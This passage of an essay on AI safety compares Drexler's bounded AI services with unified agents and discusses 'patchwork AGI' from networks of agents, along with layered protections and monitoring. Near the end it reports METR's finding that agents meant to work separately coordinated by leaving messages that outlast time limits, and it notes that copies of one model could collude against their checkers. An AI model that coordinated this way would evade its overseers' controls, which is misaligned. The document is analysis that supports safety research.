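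Ngo argues that researchers should concentrate on agents even if services arrive first, because he expects unified agents to be much more dangerous. Modest progress on making them safe could therefore be worth more than great progress on services. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. The conclusion would change if safety work on services were much easier, or if it also helped to control the agents.

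### How people use general models

General models have taken over many of the jobs that Drexler expected specialised systems to do, and companies now sell agents built on them. Both developments count against his forecast, though calling a product an "agent" is weaker evidence. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that much of what companies call agentic AI only gives an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour.

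Drexler's model depends more on whether a system has a limited task and budget than on whether it chooses its own actions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose their own actions, but each had one research question and a fixed allowance of time and money, so they were services by Drexler's definition as well as agents by most others. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that the first truly powerful AI would be a group of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent. Clark's company, Anthropic, sells such services, but his description fits how most customers use them.

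Some of this work now has the structure of Drexler's agencies. In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 Claude workflows to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to a different programming language or system. A person set the goal, and many AI workers handled limited parts of it. Software suits this approach because a computer can check whether each part works after the change.

The Bun project also fits what Ngo expected. All the workflows used Claude, so they drew on one general set of abilities, and the division of labour came from their instructions. Drexler seems to have been right that people would organise AI work as limited jobs, but these workers lack a safeguard he counted on in 2019, because each has abilities far beyond its task.

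### General intelligence from a network of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, revive the idea of distributed intelligence for a world of agents. The five researchers, from Google DeepMind, define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Their example is a financial report:

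1. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow mainly because of cost. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers have an incentive to offer specialized agents. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people can, and new technical standards, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, let them find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse and its general abilities to arrive later.

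Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent, but their scenario is less orderly than his. In his model, people assign the tasks and can inspect the work as it passes between services. A patchwork AGI could emerge among agents that many companies had built for their own purposes, without anyone planning it or noticing at first. It could also emerge suddenly, if someone introduced a better program for dividing up tasks. They would still count a network that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

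The hypothesis depends on individual agents remaining uneven. In their December 2025 paper, Tomašev and colleagues put the time horizon of most models on software tasks at under three hours. The best systems have since gone far beyond that. As single agents become more capable, fewer tasks need a network, so a single system could become general first. Cheaper specialists might still do most of the everyday work.

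No single test could show that a patchwork AGI had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a group of agents routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, calls Moltbook, an online forum where tens of thousands of AI agents post, the first agent ecology to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. He compares it to an early demonstration by the Wright brothers. Size alone would not meet Tomašev and colleagues' criterion. Moltbook would matter as a form of intelligence only if its agents could do something together that the best of them couldn't do alone.

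In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a bolder claim, that the explosion "is already here". They see it in people who work closely with AI, in agents that copy themselves and collaborate, and in what they call a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model, where different lines of argument compete. They are describing the form that growing intelligence takes, which they consider social and plural, rather than an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, so their claim is not evidence that research will keep accelerating. Their account also makes the choice between one system and many less clear, since a single network could contain some of the debate that Drexler wanted between separate services.

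A group of agents, whatever its form, can behave in ways that tests of the individual agents would miss. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules that shape how agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They would also keep markets for agents separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and have people check the agents' outputs before those outputs take effect outside the markets.

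In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents meant to work separately had been communicating and coordinating with each other. A time limit on each service is therefore not enough to keep a group bounded, because one agent can leave messages that let others continue its work after it stops. Developers would also have to control and monitor every channel between the agents, as Drexler proposed. Using copies of one model may make this harder. Tomašev and colleagues list such copying among the reasons AI groups could coordinate better than human ones, and Drexler's safeguards depend on critics that don't cooperate with the systems they check.
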